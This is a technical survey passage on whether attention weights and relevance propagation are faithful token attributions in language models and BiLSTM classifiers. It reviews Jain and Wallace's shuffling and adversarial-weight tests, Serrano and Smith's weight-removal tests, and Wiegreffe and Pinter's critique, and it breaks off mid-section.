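# Attention weights and attention-based relevance as token attributions in Transformer language models

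## What token attribution asks and how attention computes an output

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for everything that could come next. Given the words "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, predicts "barking". Token attribution tries to score each part of the text by how much it contributed to a prediction like this one. One method uses attention weights as the scores. These are numbers the model computes when it combines information from different places in the text. The model already computes them for every prediction, but researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether they explain anything. Another method, relevance propagation, starts from the prediction and divides it backward through the network until every input word has a share.

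The dog example comes from Yin and Neubig (2022), *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. A standard gradient-based score picked out the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". When they scored the words for "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" stood out, and for "barking" rather than "walking", "stop" did. Which words mattered therefore depends on which output is being explained, and often on which alternative it is compared with.

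Strictly, models work on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller word pieces, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. For every token $w$ in its vocabulary the model computes an output logit $z_w$, an unnormalized score, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

An attribution for $w$ is a list of numbers, one per input token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each step of generation as a classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token each time, so methods built for classifiers also apply. Researchers attribute either the logit or the probability. The logit is cleaner, because the probability of "barking" can fall merely because another token's logit rose. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability,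 and it also leaves a difference such as $z_{\text{barking}} - z_{\text{crying}}$ unchanged, though it shifts each individual logit.

The scores can change greatly with the target. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compares attributions for two words that the small model Llama 3.2 1B could use to describe a person. The logit for "liberal" depended most on the input token "Columbia", and the logit for "conservative" depended most on "the South".

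Describing where a model's attention weights are large is a different task from token attribution. An attention weight measures how heavily one position draws on another at one point in the computation. By that point, the vectors at those positions may already contain information from other tokens, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out. An attribution has to cover the whole path from the input to the output. Attention weights might still be good attributions, but this has to be shown.

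### One attention head

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which most current language models use in some form. Each token starts as a vector from a learned embedding table, and the layers then update the vector at each position. Here $x_j$ denotes the vector at position $j$ as it enters a layer. Attention is the part of the layer that moves information between positions, and its basic unit is the head.

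Take the head's computation at position $i$, say the last one, "from". Three learned matrices produce a query for position $i$, and a key and a value vector for every position $j$ that it can draw on:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, describe the query as a request for information. The match between the query and each key gives the attention logit:

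$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so long vectors would give large attention logits without the division. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these would push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish, which makes training hard. A model that writes from left to right also sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every position after $i$, so that nothing flows back from the future. Softmax then gives the attention weights, and the head's output is the sum of the value vectors under those weights:

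$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Suppose the head attends over only two tokens, "from" and "dog", with $d_k = 4$ and dot products of 2.77 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$ gives attention logits of about 1.39 and 0. Their exponentials are about 4 and 1, so "from" gets a weight of 0.8 and "dog" gets 0.2.

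### The rest of the layer

A layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model used eight, each working in 64 dimensions while the position vectors had 512. A further matrix $W_O^h$ maps the output of head $h$ back to full width, and the results add up. Leaving out normalization for a moment, the whole layer is two additions, in the arrangement that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use:

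$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \sum_h W_O^h\, o_i^h, \qquad x_i' = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The terms $x_i$ and $\tilde{x}_i$ on the right are the residual connections. Each block adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, so information about a position's own token can travel up through the model without passing through any attention weight.

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately:

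$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\, g(W_1 x)$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function. The 2017 version set negative entries to zero. Models in the style of Llama, Meta's open-weight family, typically use a more elaborate function, SwiGLU, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). This layer can decide a prediction. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, gave the small model Phi-1.5 a prompt about where the ice bear lives, and it predicted "Arctic". They then switched off one feed-forward neuron that responded to text about cold and strongly amplified another tied to sweets. The model now put ice bears in a candy store. The researchers had not edited a single attention weight.

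Normalization keeps the vectors at a steady scale, which stabilizes training. Recent models apply it before each block, whereas the original applied it afterwards. A common form is RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

with $d$ the number of entries in $x$, followed by a learned scale for each entry. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first. Either way the divisor depends on the whole vector, so the same addition counts for less when other parts of the model have already made the vector long. This is one of several places where contributions stop being simply additive.

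After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at the final position, $n$, and takes its dot product with a learned vector $u_w$ for each vocabulary token $w$. These dot products are the output logits $z_w$.

Many new models no longer have softmax attention weights in every layer. In Solar Open 2, 12 of the 48 layers use softmax attention and 36 use linear attention, which accumulates the context in a fixed-size state, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the same three-to-one ratio of linear to softmax layers for Qwen3.8, from August 2026. Explanations based on softmax attention weights cover only a quarter of the layers in such models.

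### A weight is one factor in a contribution

Consider only the direct route from one head at the last position to an output logit, ignoring later layers and the final normalization. Ferrando and colleagues give the contribution of position $j$ along this route, which in the notation above is:

$$c_{j \to w} = a_{nj} \,\bigl( u_w \cdot W_O v_j \bigr)$$

The attention weight is the first factor. The second depends on what the value vector contains and on which output token $w$ is under study. With the weights from the earlier example and some invented value effects, the sums look like this:

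| Token | Attention weight | Value effect on "barking" | Contribution to "barking" | Value effect on "crying" | Contribution to "crying" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| dog | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |

"From" has four times the attention weight of "dog" but contributes half as much to "barking". For "crying", "from" contributes more than "dog", whose contribution is negative. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot represent that contribution.

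The weight column must be the same for both words because the model computes its attention weights before any output logits, and one pass through the network produces the logits for the entire vocabulary. Achtibat and colleagues criticize this when they write that attention is not class-specific. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that attention weights show where a model attends, which can differ from what affects its output.

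Multiplying by the value effect only partly fixes this problem, because the formula above holds the weights fixed. A token also affects the weights through its key. Since the weights sum to one, a larger weight for "dog" reduces the total weight on the other tokens.

### Removing a token, or taking a derivative

Several attribution methods skip the internals and ask how the output responds to the input. The bluntest is leave-one-out. With $f$ for the chosen output logit, the score of token $i$ is the drop when someone takes it out and runs the model again:

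$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Researchers may delete the token, mask it or set its embedding to zero, and these choices can give different results. The method takes $n+1$ runs for $n$ tokens. Bastings and Filippova warn that the altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data. The output can then drop because the input is strange rather than because the token mattered.

The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ measures how fast the output changes as the embedding of token $i$ changes slightly. It is a vector, and its length can serve as a score. Gradient × input takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, $\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$, which gives a signed number. Bastings and Filippova interpret the gradient as sensitivity, meaning how much a change would matter, and gradient × input as an estimate of the effect of the actual input. One forward and one backward pass give either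 score for all the tokens.

The three can disagree even when the inputs are just two numbers. In the table below, leaving an input out means setting it to zero, and each cell lists the score of $x_1$ and then the score of $x_2$.

| Function and inputs | Output | Leave-one-out | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ at (3, 2) | 6 | 6, 6 | 2, 3 | 6, 6 |
| $x_1^2 x_2$ at (3, 1) | 9 | 9, 9 | 6, 9 | 18, 9 |
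| $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ at (2, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

For the product, the gradient ranks $x_2$ higher, because a change in $x_2$ is multiplied by the larger number. The other two methods give each input credit for the whole output of 6, for a total of 12, because removing either input makes the output zero. With $x_1^2 x_2$, the three methods give three different rankings. Inputs commonly enter a formula twice in a Transformer, where the same token supplies both a key and a value vector.

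The last row shows saturation. The function is flat at that point, so both gradient scores are zero even though removing $x_1$ halves the output. Pramanik and colleagues use this weakness to argue for adding second derivatives to the score. Second derivatives help where the function curves but do little on a plateau, and their own example of a saturated function, $\log(1 + e^t)$ for very negative $t$, has a second derivative about as tiny as its first. Their method also includes a term that measures the effect of masking the token, and on a plateau the score has to rely on that term. Leave-one-out fails in a different case. If both inputs of the last function equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, although together they account for the whole output.

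### Faithful and plausible explanations

Because the methods disagree, we need a standard for comparing them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that researchers often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and acts on that explanation because he or she takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

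People cannot check whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people already understood how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Testing whether users do better with explanations than without them does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights reflected nothing about how the model decided.

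It is easy to make the same mistake with the dog example. A heat map that highlights "dog" for "barking" looks right because readers know that dogs bark, whether or not the model used the word. Yin and Neubig ran part of their evaluation on sentences where grammar determines the relevant word, such as the noun that a pronoun must agree with. This is more careful than trusting intuition, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it still leans toward plausibility, because a model can get the pronoun right without relying on that noun.

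Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that any method would pass a strict test. An explanation simplifies the model's computation and so loses information, which means it will misrepresent the computation for some input. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, either for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input. They also insisted that nobody should assume attention is faithful just because it is part of the model.

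### Attention in the 2019 classifiers

The argument over attention as explanation began with an older and simpler kind of model. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied classifiers that read a text, for instance a film review, with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the words in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each. A single attention layer scores the hidden states, and the output layer receives their weighted sum:

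$$e_t = r \cdot \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(e), \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma\Bigl(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Bigr)$$

The query $Q$ represents a question or a second text if the task has one. If the task has only one text, $Q$ is a learned constant or the model omits it. The remaining letters are learned parameters, except $\sigma$, which turns the result into a prediction.

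The recurrent classifier has one attention weight per word, and everything that reaches the output layer passes through that one weighted sum. The encoder of the original Transformer has six layers of eight heads, which give 48 weights for every pair of positions, and residual connections bypass all of them. Attention is therefore easier to read as explanation in the recurrent classifier. Even there, a hidden state carries information from the surrounding words, so a large weight on the state at "waste" does not mean that the word "waste" alone was responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, answered Jain and Wallace with experiments on the same kind of recurrent network, so neither side's results carry over to Transformers without further argument.

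## Early tests of whether attention weights track what changes a prediction

By 2019, researchers in language processing often used heat maps of attention weights to show why a model had made a prediction. Jain and Wallace tested the assumption behind those heat maps, which one of them had relied on in his own earlier work. Their argument has two premises. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, then

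- the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, such as gradients and leave-one-out scores;
- different weights should produce a different prediction, since otherwise they would explain the original prediction just as well.

Neither held consistently in their recurrent classifiers, and they concluded that attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations. One can accept all of their measurements and still dispute this conclusion by rejecting one of its premises.

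### The classifiers and the texts

Most of the results come from the BiLSTM classifier described above. For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained an averaging encoder with the same attention layer on top. This encoder passes each word's embedding through one small layer and never mixes words, so the hidden state at "waste" depends on "waste" alone. They also tried convolutional encoders, which mix only neighboring words. Scoring the states with the scaled dot product, as Transformers do, gave results comparable to those from the older additive formula.

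Seven of the tasks were two-way classifications. Five of these covered the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and of whole film reviews (IMDB), tweets about adverse drug reactions, newsgroup posts on hockey or baseball, and news on business or world affairs. The other two used hospital discharge summaries to detect diabetes and to tell acute from chronic anemia. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering on CNN articles and on bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories, and SNLI, a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

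### Agreement with other importance scores

To compare two scorings of the same words, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ, which looks only at order. Take every pair of words and check whether both scorings put the same one higher. With $C$ pairs in agreement, $D$ in disagreement and no ties among $n$ words,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If attention ranks three words "waste", "time", "movie" and the gradient ranks them "waste", "movie", "time", both rankings put two of the three pairs in the same order and disagree on the third, so τ is 1/3. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.1 means that they agree on 55%.

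A word's leave-one-out score was the change in the output distribution after removing that word. Its gradient score was the absolute derivative of the output with respect to the input entry that marks which word is present, which equals the size of gradient × input for the word's embedding. The table gives the average τ between attention weights and these scores, or the range across classes where Jain and Wallace reported each class separately.

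| Task | Average length in tokens | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
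| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, three tasks | 8–421 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The BiLSTM correlations are positive but weak. On the hospital records they are statistically significant for every document, mostly because the documents are so long that even a weak correlation reaches significance.

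Jain and Wallace's explanation for the gap between the encoders is that a BiLSTM computes attention over hidden states that every word in the text may have influenced, while the heat map displays the weights as if they belonged to the original words. The algebra bears this out. They computed the gradients while holding the attention weights fixed, because they wanted to know how the output responds to a small change in a word that keeps the attention shown in the heat map. (CP-LRP, a later method for Transformers, also treats the weights as constants.) For a two-way classifier the gradient is then

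$$\nabla_{x_t}\hat{y} = \sigma'\,\sum_s \alpha_s\, \nabla_{x_t}(\theta \cdot h_s)$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the output function and is the same for every word. In a BiLSTM, word $t$ affects many hidden states $h_s$, so its gradient depends on many attention weights. In the averaging encoder, it affects only its own state, and the sum shrinks to a single term with $\alpha_t$ as a factor. Some of the agreement in the last column is therefore built in. It cannot all come from fixing the weights, because leave-one-out lets them change and also agreed better with attention in the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average.

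Kendall's τ can be low even if two rankings have the same words at the top, because a long review contains many words that hardly matter and their order is more or less random. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but replied that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, typically by 0.2 or more, with SNLI the only exception. Jain and Wallace still could not rule out that attention agrees well with the other scores on the top few words.

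That reply doesn't hold for Transformers. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) repeated the comparison on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a compact Transformer. In DistilBERT, almost none of the methods correlated strongly with one another, whether or not they used attention. When the alternatives also disagree with one another, a low τ between attention and one of them doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

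### Shuffling the weights

For the second premise, Jain and Wallace left the trained model and its hidden states alone and changed only the attention weights. The simplest version is a shuffle:

1. Run the classifier on a text and record its weights and its output $\hat{y}$.
2. Assign the same weights to the words in a random order, and compute the output again from the unchanged hidden states.
3. Measure how far the output moved.
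4. Repeat this 100 times and take the median.

They measured the movement by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all classes:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}, \hat{y}') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \lvert \hat{y}_c - \hat{y}'_c \rvert$$

With two classes, this distance is the size of the change in either class's probability. If the predicted probability that a review is positive rises from 1% to 3%, the distance is 0.02.

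Their main example is a film review whose writer considered leaving the theater after fifteen minutes and later writes "what a waste of time". The BiLSTM gave the review a probability of about 0.01 of being positive, and the attention weights highlighted "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Shuffling also had little effect on many other texts, including some where one word had a very large weight. Someone reading a heat map of the weights would expect moving such a large weight to change the output a great deal.

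Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, offered an explanation. If the hidden states are nearly alike, their weighted average comes out nearly the same whatever the weights are. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar{h})$$

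A conicity of 1 means that all the states point the same way. Ordinary LSTM classifiers had values from 0.43 to 0.77. On IMDB the value was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions. Adding a penalty on conicity during training lowered it to 0.08 on IMDB and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. In the models trained with this penalty, shuffling the attention weights did affect predictions, and the weights agreed better with gradients.

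So when shuffling the attention weights doesn't change the prediction, the reason may have more to do with the encoder than with attention. But similar encoder states can't fully explain the results. Conicity on the diabetes records was 0.61, well within the usual range, yet this was the one task where Jain and Wallace found that predictions were clearly sensitive to the weights.

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) shuffled the weights in Transformers' self-attention layers and found that performance dropped substantially, unlike in recurrent classifiers that read a single text. This shows that Transformers need roughly the weights they compute, but shuffling does not test whether the largest weights fall on the tokens that contributed most to the prediction.

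### Searching for different weights with the same output

A random shuffle may miss the most striking alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them. They looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged, and called these adversarial attention. To compare two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each one lies from their average $m = (\alpha + \beta)/2$:

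$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \beta_t \ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical. If "from" has a weight of 0.8 and "dog" has 0.2, swapping the two gives a divergence of about 0.19. The maximum is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, which occurs only when no word has weight in both sets.

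For each text, the search looks for $k$ alternatives at once:

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}} \; \sum_{i} \mathrm{JSD}\bigl(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha\bigr) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\bigl(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}\bigr)$$

subject to $\mathrm{TVD} \le \epsilon$ between the original output and the output under each alternative. The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the original weights, and the second pushes them away from one another. Jain and Wallace set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small changes add up. In practice they used a standard gradient-based optimizer with a heavy penalty for exceeding $\epsilon$. They then recorded the largest divergence among the alternatives that stayed within the tolerance.

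For many texts it came close to 0.69. In the film review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading. They expected such alternatives to be rarer where the original weights concentrated on one word, but found them only slightly rarer.

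The tolerance is loose for confident predictions like this one. At a probability of 0.01, it allows anything from 0 to 0.02, so any weights that make the prediction more negative pass automatically. The weight on "was" also applies to a hidden state, which may reflect the tone of the whole review. The alternative heat map looks absurd partly because it labels that state with the word "was".

Diabetes was the exception. When the model detected diabetes in a record, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternative weights close to the original ones. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, and that the prediction drops when the model attends to them too little. For records without diabetes, they again found very different weights that gave the same output, which makes sense because no particular word shows that a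 patient does not have the disease.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged several limits to their tests. Gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and it is unclear exactly how high τ would have to be for attention to count as reliable. A text may also contain several pieces of evidence that are each enough to support the prediction. The original weights could then be one of several sufficient explanations, though Jain and Wallace would prefer a model to highlight all of them. They also granted that the adversarial weights might be very unlikely under the trained attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar objection, that the test detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them. Finally, Jain and Wallace studied only a few kinds of attention, mostly on top of recurrent encoders, and no tasks where the model generates text, such as translation.

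### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently at about the same time, used an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They tested only whether attention weights rank the hidden states, rather than the original words, by their importance to the final decision. Attention therefore cannot fail this test merely because the encoder mixes information between words and a hidden state no longer represents only its own word.

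They set one or more attention weights to zero, scaled up the rest so that they again summed to one, and reran the classification layer. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the largest leaves 0.3 and 0.2, which become 0.6 and 0.4. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink toward zero in a way that didn't occur in the classifier's training. They mainly counted decision flips, which are cases where the model's top class changed.

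Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics or predict the star ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some had a single attention layer over all the words. Others first combined words into sentences and then attended over the sentences, and for these Serrano and Smith tested only the sentence layer. They tried both designs with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that covers two neighbors on each side, and with no encoder.

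They first compared removing the largest attention weight with removing another weight chosen at random. The percentages below are for the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders.

| Dataset | Only removing the largest flips the decision | Only removing the random one does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
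| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was about three to nine times as often the removal of the largest weight, so the weights carry information about importance. But removing the largest weight left the decision unchanged in 86 to 91% of cases, even though these models typically attend over ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith think redundancy is part of the reason, since a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Leave-one-out also misses the importance of redundant sentences.

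To get around redundancy they removed several weights at a time. Starting from the top of a ranking, they deleted states until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few deletions. They compared the order of the attention weights with a random order and with an order based on the gradient of the top class's probability $p_{\text{top}}$ with respect to each weight. The classifier after the attention layer was linear up to its softmax, so this gradient has a simple form. With $w_c$ for the output vector of class $c$,

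$$\frac{\partial p_{\text{top}}}{\partial \alpha_t} = p_{\text{top}}\Bigl(w_{\text{top}} \cdot h_t - \sum_c p_c\, w_c \cdot h_t\Bigr)$$

It measures how much the state $h_t$ favors the predicted class over the probability-weighted average of all classes. This is close to the value effect in the "barking" example, and the attention weight is the other factor in the contribution. Serrano and Smith also tried multiplying this measure by the attention weight.

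Attention order often did better than random order but worse than gradient order. In all 16 models with an encoder, gradient order flipped the decision sooner than attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In ten of them, it needed fewer deletions for more than half of the test texts. Ordering by the product of the two usually did slightly better still. The gradient has an advantage in this test because it uses the predicted class, which the deletions are meant to change. A state with a large attention weight can push toward another class, and deleting it would then strengthen the original decision. Serrano and Smith accept that their test counts such a state as unimportant, although one could reasonably define importance as influence toward any class.

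The gradient's advantage came from texts that needed several deletions, not from ranking a better state first. Serrano and Smith found that in 14 of the 24 models, deleting the state ranked first by the gradient flipped fewer decisions than deleting the state ranked first by attention.

In the word-level models with recurrent encoders, every ranking took surprisingly many deletions to change the decision. These models often attend over hundreds of words, and often most of those words had to be deleted. An explanation that lists hundreds of words is of little use even if it is correct. Models with convolutional encoders needed far fewer deletions, and models with no encoder needed fewer still. Without an encoder, attention ranked the states about as well as the gradient did, or better. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states.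 This fits the contrast Jain and Wallace found, using a different test, between the BiLSTM and the averaging encoder.

Serrano and Smith reach a milder conclusion than Jain and Wallace. They call attention a noisy predictor of importance, since the largest weight usually matters more than a random one. They reject using attention weights as a ranking that identifies the states responsible for a decision, but they leave open that attention may be interpretable in other ways.

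They also warned that counting decision flips would not suit language models, where almost any change may alter the top word among tens of thousands, and that attention with several heads or in lower layers might behave differently. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly used classifiers. Its experiments shift attention inside models that generate text, including GPT-2 and two small Llama models, and test whether their behavior changes as predicted. *Contribution Weights* (2026) removes tokens from the input of current language models and finds that raw attention weights predict the resulting damage less well than a measure that also includes the vectors the weights multiply.

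## Wiegreffe and Pinter's critique and their four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter answered Jain and Wallace in the same year, first in a blog post and then in a conference paper, "Attention is not not Explanation". The double negative is exact, because they argued that the earlier experiments had failed to show that attention weights do not explain predictions, but did not claim that the weights do explain them.

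Wiegreffe and Pinter did not challenge half of Jain and Wallace's case. They were convinced by the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out scores, which showed that attention agreed with these scores only weakly. The blog post had been more critical. According to Jain and Wiegreffe's (2023) joint retrospective, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, it questioned the use of rank correlation and pointed to missing baselines. Jain and Wallace then revised their paper, and the published critique responds to the revised version. Wiegreffe and Pinter may have conceded too much. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* later found that the other importance scores also disagree among themselves in Transformers, and it rejected agreement between methods as a criterion altogether.

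### Two objections to swapping the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter criticize the experiments in which Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights and kept the prediction. They object first that a trained attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, and that it learned to do so together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed that layer and wrote new weights into the weighted sum, separately for each text. To move the emphasis in their film review from "waste" to "was", a real attention layer would need parameters that give the state at "was" a high score. Those parameters would also determine the score of every state in every other text. Jain and Wallace did not show that a working classifier with such parameters exists.

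This weakens the evidence from the adversarial search more than the evidence from the shuffle. If almost any weights leave the output for a review near 0.01, the output hardly depends on the particular weights, whether or not a trained attention layer could have produced the alternatives.

The other objection is that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding a second one does not make the first false. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a second one is easy to find. In a two-way classifier, the weights affect the output only through one number:

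$$\sum_t \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Suppose three hidden states have scores $s_t$ of 3, 1 and −1. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of 1.8, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so different weights can produce the same output. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, whose weights must sum to one. That leaves 178 free choices, and holding the output fixed removes only one of them. Question answering has many possible outputs, and Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights changed the predictions on CNN articles considerably.

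Jain and Wiegreffe recount that Jain accepted both points in a blog reply and asked a question about each. The first was why researchers show heat maps for a handful of examples if only the attention model as a whole is meaningful. The second was whether attention reveals which cause the model used, if a prediction can have several valid causes. Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests provide more evidence on whether the weights carry information than on Jain's second question.

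### Uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same BiLSTM classifier and six of the two-way tasks. They left out the tweets about drug reactions because some of the tweets were no longer available. They measured performance by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}$$

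Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test checks whether a task needs attention at all. They trained a second classifier that always gave every hidden state equal weight, so the attention layer only averaged the states.

| Task | F1 with learned attention | F1 with uniform weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
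| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Learned attention hardly helped in the last three rows. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news tasks. If a classifier barely needs attention, its tolerance of shuffled weights is not evidence about classifiers that do need it.

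Some earlier results fit this account. Attention and gradients had agreed least on 20 Newsgroups. Diabetes, where uniform weights reduced performance the most, was also the task where Jain and Wallace had found predictions clearly sensitive to the weights. AG News fits less well, because attention agreed with gradients there about as much as on most other tasks.

The cutoff for excluding datasets is rather arbitrary. SST's score fell by 0.009 and it was kept as a borderline case, while 20 Newsgroups' score fell by 0.008 and it was excluded. The 20 Newsgroups test set has only 334 posts, so its drop amounts to about three extra mistakes. The test also evaluates the task rather than any particular trained model. A classifier trained with uniform weights can learn to store the evidence elsewhere, but one trained with attention may still rely on the weights it learned.

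### Eight random seeds

Jain and Wallace measured how much their adversarial weights differed from the originals, but not how much attention varies between ordinary classifiers. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured that variation by training the same classifier from eight different random starting points and comparing the attention weights on each test text. Both comparisons used Jensen-Shannon divergence.

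On SST, the attention weights changed surprisingly little between random initializations. On Diabetes, changing the initialization alone made the weights vary a lot for patients without the disease, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less remarkable than they seemed.

The same variation can also count against attention. If a heat map changes with the model's random initialization while the predictions stay much the same, it is unclear what the heat map explains. Jain and Wiegreffe later offered this less favorable reading as an alternative to the original one. The results don't establish either reading. Classifiers trained from different initializations are different models and may reach the same answer in different ways, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ.

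### Learned weights as a guide for a simpler classifier

To find out whether attention weights pick out informative words, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a word-by-word classifier like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, except that its weights $g_t$ come from outside. With $x_t$ for the embedding of word $t$,

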